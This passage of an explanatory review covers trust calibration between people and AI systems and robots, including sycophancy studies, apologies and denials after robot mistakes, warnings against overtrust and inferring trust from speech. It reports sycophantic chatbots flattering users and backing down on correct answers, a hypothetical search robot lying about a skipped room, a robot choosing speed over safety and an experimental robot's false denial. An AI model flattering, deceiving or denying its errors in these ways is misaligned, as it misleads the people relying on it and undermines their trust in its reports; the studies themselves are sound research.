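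If the pattern holds, removing the praise from a sycophantic chatbot would make things worse, because users would lose a clue to its sycophancy and be more likely to mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair".

People may also trust agreement less when they can tell it is wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) gave some of its 100 participants a model that went along with factual errors. These participants relied on it only 58% of the time, and trusted it less after the task than before. People can notice a factual error during a task, but someone who is told they were right to ignore their sister's calls may never get a second opinion.

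### Whether people reward flattery or punish criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results could mean either that approval raised trust or that disapproval lowered it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested an assistant with no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Of the other three versions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees.

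People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.7 versus 4.3 out of 5) and thought it less respectful. They didn't trust the agreeable versions significantly more than the ordinary one. This suggests that criticism lowers trust in an AI more than extra flattery raises it. But the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. It sided with the user in 72% to 80% of cases, in tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

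| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy after a user argued for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 82% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 9% |

Each column comes from a different set of questions, so the figures can be compared only within a column. For someone who asks a question and accepts the answer, the four versions are equally reliable and deserve the same trust. For someone who tends to argue, the accuracy-first version deserves much more trust than the others, but people trusted it less than the ordinary one. They couldn't see its advantage because they were discussing opinions with no right answer. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

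People may want something other than accuracy from conversations with AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. After three weeks, users were almost as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

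Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label, and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but that it changed their view of the conflict just as much. A label doesn't help people work out what an honest adviser would have said.

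### Whether human-like cues mislead or help

Some researchers think human-like cues inflate trust, because people start to expect human competence and goodwill from a machine that has merely copied the manner. Others think these cues make an AI easier to work with, since people already know how to coordinate with a speaker who is polite, shows emotion and says "I". The evidence for the two views comes from studies that measured different things:

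| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Whether the AI's reliability varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Miller | Etiquette | Fault diagnosis, trust | Yes |
| de Visser and colleagues | Human-likeness | Trust as advice got worse | Yes |
| Bailey | Emojis | Accuracy, trust | Yes |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice, "I" | Perceived accuracy and risk | No |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth, personal references | Decisions, confidence in experts, trust | No |
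| Cheng and colleagues | Approval, human-like style | Trust, judgement of one's own conduct | No |

The evidence for inflated trust consists mostly of ratings of trust and perceived accuracy. These ratings show that a cue can persuade people, but not that they end up trusting the AI too much. If people trusted an AI too little to begin with, a friendly voice could bring their trust closer to the level the AI deserves, but only by luck, because the same voice would raise trust in a worse AI just as much. De Visser's experiments are stronger evidence because trust stayed up while the advice got worse.

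The best evidence that human-like behaviour helps is that fault diagnosis improved with a polite aid. Bailey's thesis cites other studies in which emojis made chatbots seem more credible or more enjoyable to use, but these don't show that people understood the chatbots any better. An experiment in the thesis found that human-like features helped an unreliable AI keep people's trust, as the critics predict.

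The two sides are partly talking about different cues. An aid that waits for a pause saves people's attention, and the voice assistant in Das and colleagues' drone experiment saved time by leaving out what its listener already knew. A considerate colleague would do the same, but these behaviours are useful even to someone who feels nothing about them. Greetings, praise and smiling faces have no such use in most tasks, although they may help when people also want comfort.

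Designers can also make an emotional cue informative by tying it to what is happening. Suppose a search robot sends 200 messages during a mission, and four of them warn of danger. If it uses an urgent voice only for those four, a rescuer who hears that voice knows to look up at once. If it also sounds urgent in 36 routine messages, because the designer wanted it to seem committed to the team, the urgent voice means danger only one time in ten.

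## What an AI says after it makes a mistake

Suppose a search robot reports that room 204 is empty, and a rescuer later finds an injured man there. How much less the rescuer should trust the robot depends partly on its record. If it got 190 of its first 200 rooms right, this mistake lowers its success rate only from 95% to 94.5%. If room 204 was the third room it searched and it got the first two right, the rate drops from 100% to 67%.

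A mistake can also be the first sign that conditions have changed. If smoke has just reached the second floor, the robot's record in 200 clear rooms is a poor guide to how it will do in the next room. Its next message could help the rescuer check for such a change, or it could just make the rescuer feel better about the robot.

### What each message adds

Researchers call a failure that damages trust a trust violation. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, divide the messages that try to repair the damage into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The table gives an example of each, along with a plain acknowledgement and a warning before the search:

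| Message | What the robot might report | What the rescuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "There's smoke in room 204. I may miss people there." | Where a mistake is likely, in time to send someone else |
| Acknowledgement | "I reported room 204 as empty. That was wrong." | The robot has registered the mistake |
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed the man in room 204." | The robot accepts responsibility |
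| Explanation | "Smoke hid the far corner from my camera." | Which other rooms may need a second search |
| Denial | "My search was correct. He must have come in later." | If true, the robot did nothing wrong |
| Promise | "I won't miss anyone in the remaining rooms." | Nothing, unless something has changed |

Real messages often combine several of these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on "apologies" may therefore have tested quite different messages.

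### Failures of ability and breaches of integrity

The robot could have missed the man because of the smoke, or it could have skipped the room to save time and reported it as searched. The false report is the same in both cases, but missing him in the smoke is a failure of ability, while lying about the search is a breach of integrity. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the other person accepts.

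Research on people suggests that the best response depends on this difference. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The interviewer told her that her references said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. She had supposedly not known the tax rules in some versions, and done it on purpose in others. She either apologised and accepted responsibility, or denied it and blamed office politics. In both cases she assured the interviewer that it wouldn't happen in the new job.

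An apology generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in participants' ratings of her honesty, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence. Neither response seemed to restore trust fully, judging by the ratings of a separate group who saw the interview before and after the accusation.

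Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people interpret single events. People assume that a skilled person sometimes fails but an unskilled person rarely succeeds, so they conclude little from one failure. They also assume that dishonest people often behave honestly but honest people almost never cheat, so trust is hard to regain after one proven lie. An apology admits guilt and signals an intention to improve. The admission does little harm after a failure of ability, but after a breach of integrity it can do more harm than the signal does good.

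Bayes' rule shows how much more a lie can damage trust than an error. Suppose a rescuer thinks there is a 90% chance that a robot is capable and a 90% chance that it is honest. A capable robot gets 10% of rooms wrong and an incapable one gets 40% wrong. An honest robot lies about one room in 1,000 and a dishonest one lies about one in ten. One wrong report lowers the chance that the robot is capable to 69%, and four right reports bring it back to 90%. One lie lowers the chance that it is honest to 8%, and it takes 45 honest reports to bring that back to 90%.

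In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the accountant guilty. Participants trusted a guilty accountant more if she had apologised, and an innocent one more if she had denied the accusation. But when she was guilty of deliberately filing a false return, participants trusted her almost as much on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had admitted it. A developer who trained an AI to keep people's trust after a breach of integrity might therefore end up training it to lie.

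People's reasons for forgiving a skilled person's failure may also apply poorly to AI. An accountant who misapplies a tax rule can study it and do better next year. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but it will often make the same mistake with the next user until its developers change something.

### When a robot chose the risk

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared two explanations for the same kind of accident. Forty-four students went on simulated military missions with a partner who was supposed to steer them around explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the rest. On each of two missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of them. After one explosion, the partner said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." After the other, the partner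 said they had been losing time, so it had chosen the quickest route.

Students rated the partner's ability, its integrity and its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Chose speed | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
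| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Chose speed | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Chose speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Students reacted much the same way to the robot and the soldier. Blaming the sensor restored perceived benevolence and integrity almost completely, while admitting the choice lowered perceived benevolence further than the explosion had. Every mission included an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust would have recovered without one.

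The explanation that repaired less trust was at least as useful for calibration. Students who heard it learned that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety, so they were right to think the partner less benevolent. Students thought the partner more able after the other explanation, which is harder to justify, because a sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably be too weak to detect the next.

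Attempts to repair trust also failed after ethical violations in Schelble, Lopez and colleagues' *Towards Ethical AI* (2024). Forty teams, each with two people and an AI teammate, completed three missions. In each mission the AI did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied responsibility. Teams with an unethical AI trusted it less, and neither response restored their trust. Those teams scored no worse, though, and took less time.

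People may separate trust in an AI's conduct from trust in its work. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes focus groups in which participants thought worse of an AI teammate that had behaved unethically, but said they could still trust it to perform tasks. That is sensible if the misconduct doesn't affect the AI's tasks, but it wouldn't be for the robot that lied about room 204, because that robot's job is to give reports.

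In a related experiment by Schelble, trust in the AI had returned by the third mission to the level measured after the first. The unethical AI misbehaved in all three missions, so the recovery may mean that people got used to its behaviour.

It is less clear whether robots should deny breaches of integrity, as the accountant did to her advantage. In Sebo's *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people interacted with a robot that broke their trust. They were most likely to retaliate when its failure appeared to be a breach of integrity and it denied responsibility. But Kox and colleagues note that other robot studies have found denials more effective after such breaches. The difference may depend partly on how much people can see for themselves. The accountant's denial was plausible because her interviewer had only hearsay, but someone who has just watched a robot fail is much less likely to believe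 its denial.

### When the robot keeps failing

Robots that are learning a task are likely to fail more than once. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses made the robot seem as trustworthy as it had before its mistakes. Denials did worst. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, restoring people's belief that the robot meant well but not their belief that it was capable or had integrity.

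A second experiment used exact wordings that show how little such messages can contain. In Esterwood and Robert's *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), 400 people checked boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked for them. For most participants it picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns. Depending on the group, it then gave no message or one of these:

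- **Apology:** "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- **Denial:** "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- **Promise:** "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

The denial was false, and participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match. The promise came true for two boxes and then failed.

The more people believed the robot could have feelings, the better their trust held up after an apology or a denial. There was no such pattern for promises. Among people who saw the robot as highly capable of feeling, apologies and denials kept working through all three mistakes, unlike in the "three strikes" experiment.

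But the robot was right 70% of the time whatever it said and whatever people believed about its feelings. Someone who forgave it because it seemed sorry had no better reason to expect the right box from it than someone who thought it was just a machine. Esterwood and Robert point out that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as conscious, but that this might be deceptive.

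Repair messages help only a little on average. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants that compared repair messages with no repair, as reported in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to matter in practice.

Promises carry an extra risk. *WSM-Aware HRI (2026)*, which proposes using a language model to guide how robots recover from failures, cites evidence that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. This makes sense because the person learns both that the robot failed again and that its promises are unreliable.

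### Apologies from chatbots

Chatbots based on language models apologise often and fluently. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which apologies they preferred. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot made one of three mistakes: it recommended nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave the wrong time for a booking. Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one described how the mistake might have affected the user.

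People preferred explanatory apologies overall, most clearly after the wrong booking time. After the biased career advice, they preferred empathic apologies, partly because some saw the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, as an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented citation. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented citation or the biased advice than after the booking error.

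The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether the apology led them to trust the chatbot the right amount. This matters in the conversation about the citation. In the explanatory version, the chatbot blames the mistake on generating answers from its training data "without realtime verification", and then offers another citation. The user in the script replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" But if the chatbot's explanation is right, she should check the new citation too, since the chatbot presumably produced it the same way.

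A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake may also be wrong. The research on faithfulness found that a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. A promise such as "I'll remember that next time" can also be empty if the chatbot has no memory between conversations.

Even an apology may not mean that the chatbot was wrong, because sycophantic models tend to back down when users object. Suppose users challenge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the chatbot apologises for 90 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Only 90 of the 150 apologies (60%) would then follow a wrong answer, and a user who took every apology as proof of an error would reject 60 right answers.

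### When trust should recover

Experiments on trust repair usually count a message as successful if trust rises again after a failure, and as fully successful if trust returns to its earlier level. That goal makes sense only if the earlier level was warranted. Someone who had seen the warehouse robot pick two correct boxes might have expected it to be right 95% of the time. The robot was right only 70% of the time, so an apology that restored this expectation after the third box would leave the person overestimating its accuracy by 25 percentage points. The failure of repair in the "three strikes" experiment may therefore have helped, in part, to bring people's trust closer to the robot's accuracy.

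Trust should recover after a mistake if the mistake was unrepresentative. If the search robot is right in 95% of rooms, it will still get about one room in 20 wrong, and a rescuer who stops using it after one mistake is overreacting. An apology might help, but so would a reminder of the robot's record. The record would also help the rescuer judge a less accurate robot correctly.

Trust should also recover if someone has fixed the cause of a mistake. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery (2025)* gives two messages for a robot that has delivered something to the wrong room. In one, the robot apologises and promises that it won't happen again. In the other, it explains that a smudge on its cameras confused its system, and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The promise is poor evidence because a robot could make it whether or not anything had changed, whereas a recipient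 can check whether the lens is clean.

People can test a fix by watching the robot in the conditions where it used to fail. Suppose the search robot was right in 60% of smoky rooms, and its developer claims that an update has raised this to 95%. A rescuer who thinks there is an even chance that the update worked should raise that estimate to 91% after five correct reports in a row from smoky rooms. Correct reports from clear rooms would not be evidence either way if the robot always did well there. Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before trying to repair people's trust in them, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item about the "three strikes" experiment.

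An AI can also give people a reason to keep relying on it by reducing the harm its mistakes do. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which compensation repaired trust better than the other responses tested when a robot repeatedly let people down. Refunding the cost of its errors doesn't make a booking assistant more accurate, but it leaves users with less to lose. They can reasonably use it more, as long as they don't take the refund as a sign that it will make fewer mistakes.

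### Lowering trust on purpose

If people can trust an AI too much, it sometimes needs to reduce their trust. Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed in 2014 that an agent should compare how much a person trusts it with what it can actually do. As Perkins and colleagues describe this, the agent tries to repair trust that is too low and lower trust that is too high. It might therefore apologise and point to its record after an unlucky mistake, but warn people about its limits after an undeserved run of successes.

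Unlike a message after a mistake, a warning beforehand gives the person a chance to avoid the harm. It can also identify the situations where the AI is weak. Suppose the search robot has ten clear rooms and ten smoky rooms left to check, and its reports are right 95% of the time in clear rooms and 60% of the time in smoky ones. A general warning that it sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help the rescuer choose which rooms to search again, but a warning about smoke lets the rescuer concentrate on the ten smoky rooms, where about four of the robot's reports are likely to be wrong.

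Dampening can be as misleading as repair if the agent misjudges itself. In Perkins and colleagues' rescue game, warnings from a robot that was doing well made people reject its good work. A successful warning also makes customers use the product less, so a company that judges messages by usage will count it as a loss, even when it prevents an accident.

The timing of a message can also affect how persuasive it is, but the most persuasive time isn't necessarily the best. *When Robots Say No (2025)* cites an experiment in which a robot made a mistake and later asked people to follow it out of a building in a simulated emergency. More people followed it if it tried to repair their trust when it made that request than if it tried right after the mistake. But following the robot was only the right choice if it now knew the way out. If it didn't, it should have told people as early as possible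 not to follow it.

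## What people's words tell the AI, and how it can respond

An AI that tries to repair people's trust when they have too little, and lower it when they have too much, first has to work out how much they trust it. It could ask, but a rescuer working with a search robot can't stop to fill in a 12-item questionnaire after every room. People also show some of their trust in what they say as they work. A rescuer who replies "Are you sure about 204?" probably trusts the robot less than one who replies "Great, on to 205".

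### Estimating trust from speech

*Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust* (Li, Alsaid and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an AI could measure trust through conversation instead of a survey. It would ask open-ended, fairly abstract questions to avoid steering the answers. Velner, Truong and Evers (2021) suggest considering what people say together with when and how they say it. For example, a rescuer might accept a robot's advice twice in the same words, but pause for three seconds the second time.

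Mengyao Li tested the idea in a dissertation study in which people maintained the systems of a simulated space habitat. For each problem, a conversational agent recommended a procedure, and the participant chose which procedure to follow. The agent was sometimes highly reliable and sometimes not. After each of 12 decisions, it asked questions such as "How can I be more helpful next time?", and participants rated their trust in it.

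Li then trained several machine-learning models to predict the ratings from the answers. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used features of both the words and the voice, and these were the most useful:

- sentiment, or how positive the words were, allowing for phrases such as "not good"
- formants, the frequencies at which a voice carries the most energy
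- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a set of numbers that summarise the sound of speech roughly as human hearing divides it up

Pitch was less useful. It affects how trustworthy a speaker sounds to others, which is different from how much the speaker trusts them.

The model's adjusted R² was 0.71, so it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the model's typical error would be about 0.8 points. That would then be accurate enough to distinguish someone who trusted the agent a lot from someone who hardly trusted it, but not a rating of 5 from a rating of 6.

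A robot at work would probably judge people's trust less accurately than Li's model did. Li's agent asked people about its performance just after they had seen it, whereas a rescuer who says "The door's stuck" reveals nothing about their view of the robot. Some of the model's success may also come from people describing what the agent did. Anyone could predict a low rating from "You gave me the wrong procedure" without hearing distrust in the speaker's voice. Because the model learned from survey ratings, it would also reproduce any flaws in the survey.

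Individual estimates could still be valuable. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Li found that people's trust diverged when they used unreliable automation, so the average for such a group would be a poor guide to any one member's trust.

Studies of trust between people give another reason for caution. *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure* reports an attempt to predict trust within groups from voices, faces and head movements. The best model correctly classified trust as high or low only 66% of the time, and none of the nonverbal features predicted distrust. One explanation in the paper is that group members knew little about one another at the start and rated everybody much the same. Velner and colleagues also note that an earlier finding, which linked trust to how strongly people emphasise their words, may hold only at a first meeting or after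 something has damaged trust.

Other researchers study written conversations. Xin Wang, a doctoral candidate at Binghamton University, presented VizTrust, software that flags the turns in a chat where a user's trust seems to rise or fall, according to Communications of the ACM. A survey at the end of the chat might show that trust had fallen, but not which message was responsible. In a paper published in the same journal issue as the review by Tielman and colleagues, Murat Kucukosmanoglu and colleagues used sentiment analysis to explore trust in military teams that work with AI. Negative words in such settings may not show distrust of the AI, because "This is a nightmare" could refer to the AI, the smoke or the commander.

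### Calling the AI "he" or "it"

Myke Cohen, Erin Chiou and Nancy Cooke (2025) looked at whether people who call a robot "he" and thank it for its help trust it more than people who call it "the program". In the drone-reconnaissance testbed, 44 people worked in pairs alongside a synthetic pilot. The researchers counted how often participants personified the pilot (talked about it as a person) or objectified it (talked about it as a thing).

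People who used more objectifying language tended to see the AI pilot as less trustworthy and less human-like. Personifying language, such as "Ask him for 3,000 feet," was not related to either perception. Neither kind of language was related to how well the teams performed. The researchers suggest that people personify machines because it makes communication easier.

An AI therefore can't infer trust from "he" or "thank you", much as people can't infer trustworthiness from polished prose in an AI's answers. Objectifying words may indicate distrust, but the AI should give a single remark little weight. Suppose 20% of crew members distrust the pilot, and these people objectify it in 30% of their messages, compared with 15% for everyone else. One such message doubles the odds that the speaker distrusts the pilot from 1:4 to 1:2, which is still only a 33% chance. Further messages add less evidence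 than they seem to if the speaker calls every machine "the system".

Distrust may also lead people to objectify the pilot, or a failure may cause both, so a designer couldn't assume that teaching crews to say "he" would raise trust.

### How trust spreads through a team

The two people in each of those crews became more alike over time in how much they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. This may be because they saw the same events, or because they picked up opinions from each other.

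In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI. They found that trust or distrust in an AI teammate could spread when another member, human or AI, expressed it, and that it spread more easily when that member was trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain such changes in trust, but not how large the changes are.

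Hearing about other people's trust or distrust can help someone judge how far to trust an AI. If one rescuer has watched a robot miss a man in a smoky room and tells a colleague, the colleague has evidence they would otherwise lack. "I don't trust that robot" is much less useful, because the colleague can't tell whether the problem was the smoke, the robot's manner or a bad experience with a different machine.

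People can also count one failure more than once if they hear about it several times. In the earlier example of a robot that was probably capable, one wrong report lowered a rescuer's belief in its ability from 90% to 69%. If a rescuer heard about that report from two colleagues and took it for two separate failures, that belief would drop to 36%.

People can pick up distrust of a robot from one another, which makes it harder for the robot to estimate trust from speech. A newcomer may sound distrustful because of something a colleague told them, and nothing in the robot's dealings with the newcomer would explain it. An apology to the newcomer would also not reach the colleague whose trust the robot had damaged.

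### Warning people when they seem to overtrust

Whether an AI should try to raise or lower someone's trust depends on both how much the person trusts it and how well it is performing.

Okamura and Yamada's pothole software took both into account, though it judged trust from people's choices rather than their speech. At each checkpoint, it recorded whether the participant chose the automatic inspection when people were better at the job (*h* > *p*). It gave a warning if the participant had done this at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

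In the experiment, a storm began after the sixth checkpoint and made the drone less accurate than the average participant. Every press of "Auto" during the storm therefore set the flag. Here is how the rule would treat one inspector who had checked the two previous roads by hand:

| Checkpoint | Choice | Flag | Previous two flags | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Auto | 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| 11 | Auto | 1 | 0, 1 | Yes |
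| 12 | By hand | 0 | 1, 1 | No |
| 13 | Auto | 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 14 | By hand | 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| 15 | By hand | 0 | 1, 0 | No |

The inspector can press "Auto" once without a warning, which allows for a slip or a quick test of the drone. Anyone who uses it in the storm more than once every three checkpoints will get a warning.

Okamura and Yamada's reason for interrupting people is that people need new evidence to change their trust, but often won't get it unless they first change what they do. For example, someone who always leaves the inspection to the drone never finds out how well they could do it themselves.

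The researchers compared no warning with four kinds of warning: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, and the written message "This choice might not be a good idea". The results cover the 116 people who got through at least 15 checkpoints and exclude another 78 who flew off the route and ran out of time.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct reports, storm |
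|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups that got warnings inspected by hand significantly more often once the storm began, while the group without warnings did not. But only the written message led to significantly more of these inspections than no warning did. People who saw it were also better at distinguishing damaged roads from sound ones. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

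At this stage of the storm, people who inspected by hand were right about 88% of the time, and the drone was right 50% of the time. At those rates, inspecting 63% of roads by hand should give about 74% correct reports, and inspecting 22% by hand about 58%, which is close to what the researchers observed. The test may have been too small to confirm the gain, with only 18 to 29 people in each group. Even with the written message, people still used the drone for more than a third of their inspections, when they would have done better not to use it at all.

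The written message had an advantage over the reliability indicator because it appeared right after the choice it concerned, though it added no new information about the drone. Okamura and Yamada think the word "choice" also helped, because it referred to something people could change. The cartoon drone was easy to notice but didn't indicate what to do.

Outside the laboratory, the software would have to estimate how good the drone and the inspector are, and allow for people's other reasons for using the drone. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *h* by a factor, γ, that reflects how much the person wants to do the task by hand. For the inspector who is helping a stranded driver, γ might be 0.6. With *h* at 0.75, the product is 0.45, which is less than the drone's 0.5, so the software would give no warning, but only if someone had told it about the driver.

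An AI that misjudges its own ability can also make a user's trust less accurate by trying to correct it. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 90%, while its user estimates it at 75%. The user overtrusts the AI by five points, but the AI would calculate that the user undertrusts it by 15. If it persuaded the user to accept its estimate, the user would overtrust it by 20 points.

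Before showing a cue, some later systems try to predict whether it will change what a person does. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one such system, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. It compares how likely someone is to rely on a machine with and without a display of the machine's confidence, then decides whether to show the display. This spares people the added workload of watching a display all the time.

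Li's dissertation cites work by Jensen and Khan in which cues meant to lower trust made people's trust more appropriate and made them think the system had more integrity. This could reassure developers who may worry that warnings will make their product look bad.

### When the AI judges the person

A search-and-rescue robot may also need to estimate how far it can rely on its human teammates, an estimate researchers call artificial trust. If a rescuer says "I'll take the east wing", the robot should go elsewhere only if the rescuer is likely to search that wing.

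*How should an AI trust its human teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) treats a person's trustworthiness as whether they are able and willing to do a task. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) adds that the qualities that matter depend on the task. If success only requires being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only quality that matters. Willingness depends on what people expect to gain and how much time and effort the task will take. A strong rescuer might leave a heavy rock until last because moving it takes a long time, and a robot that mistook this for weakness would plan badly.

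Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, put a simple version into a search-and-rescue game. For each kind of task, such as searching rooms or removing obstacles, the robot calculated

trust = belief that the person can do it + belief that the person will

Both beliefs started at zero, and the total stayed between −1 and 1. Each relevant action moved a belief up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how much the action mattered. The belief about willingness also accounted for difficulty, on the assumption that people prefer easier tasks. The robot separately scored its confidence in each belief, and this score grew as observations agreed. It relied on a person only if both trust and confidence were high enough.

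Leaving the adjustment aside, if a player reported a critically injured victim who wasn't there, each belief would fall by 0.4, taking the robot's trust from 0 to −0.8. Two helpful actions that each added 0.2 to both beliefs would bring it back to 0.

Adding the beliefs together is convenient but can mislead, because willingness can't make up for being unable to lift a rock. A player with −0.4 for ability and +0.4 for willingness has a total of zero, the same as a player the robot has never observed. If the beliefs were probabilities, multiplying them would make more sense. Someone with a 90% chance of being able to clear the rock and a 50% chance of choosing to has a 45% chance of clearing it.

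The experiment tested ways for the robot to tell people about its estimates. Each of 120 participants played one ten-minute mission with the robot and talked to it by choosing from set phrases. Some got only the robot's ordinary messages, while the others were also shown how much it trusted them, in one of five ways. "No clear difference" in the table means that the result was not significantly different from the result for people who got only ordinary messages.

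| What participants saw | Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Robot's rating of their competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| A short message with a reason at each change | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live charts with reasons | 4.24 | 4.31 | No clear difference |
| Occasional written summaries with reasons | 4.09 | 4.51 | No clear difference |
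| Occasional charts with reasons | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |
| A live coloured chart without reasons | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.80 |

People trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied, when it gave reasons for its estimates. The coloured chart had no clear effect on trust or satisfaction. But the five versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that giving reasons caused the increases. A different student built each version, and the versions varied in many other ways.

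It also doesn't show that people's trust became better calibrated, because the researchers varied what the robot disclosed and not how good it was.

The higher competence ratings are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that participants may have used the robot's feedback to guide their behavior, which could mean either better teamwork or that people learned what the robot rewarded. Other measures, such as how often participants accepted its suggestions, showed no significant difference.

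Some of the robot's messages show how easily it could misjudge people. In one, it told players that its trust had fallen "since you lied about finding a critical victim". The robot's only evidence was that the victim wasn't where the player had said, which could also happen if the player clicked on the wrong area. In another, it thanked players for reporting a victim but said its trust in their searching had decreased because they hadn't announced the search beforehand, even though the search had succeeded.

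Few participants had much reason to take offence. The game encouraged cooperative behaviour, so the robot's trust in people was high throughout and what it told them was mostly positive. Most participants also had a computer science background, and the researchers had recruited them through personal contacts. How people react when a machine distrusts them remains largely untested. Centeio Jorge and colleagues imagine an AI that correctly judges its human co-pilot unfit to fly in fog and calls for help, while the co-pilot is convinced they can manage. Hiding the judgement would be deceptive, but announcing it could damage the partnership just when the two most need to cooperate.

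People also don't always want an AI to act on what it has learned about them. In one study in Centeio Jorge's dissertation, participants wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences and willingness only when the work wasn't critical. When it was urgent or high-stakes, they cared most about efficiency.

### Why better information may not be enough

Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that good information won't sustain teamwork by itself. A robot could report its confidence accurately, explain itself honestly and measure exactly how much its partner trusted it, and still be a poor teammate. In complex work, people and machines never have all the same information, and some decisions remain hard however well they communicate. Too much information can also tire people until they leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

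If a robot reports a perfectly calibrated 60% chance that a smoky room is empty, the rescuer still has to decide whether to risk sending someone in. A second look from the other door might help more than any further message about the first search.

Chiou and Lee propose that designers should also aim for responsivity, the ability to anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and provide it. They have five working criteria:

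| Criterion | What the AI should do | How a search robot might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources a task requires, and report in good time if it lacks them | Warn that its battery won't last for the third floor |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and preferences, and notice when they miss a signal | Repeat a warning that the rescuer didn't hear |
| Collaboration | Make it clear who does what, and take the initiative when appropriate | Offer to take the left-hand rooms |
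| Contextualisation | Keep track of changes in its surroundings, in people's feedback and in its own abilities | Search rooms twice once smoke appears |
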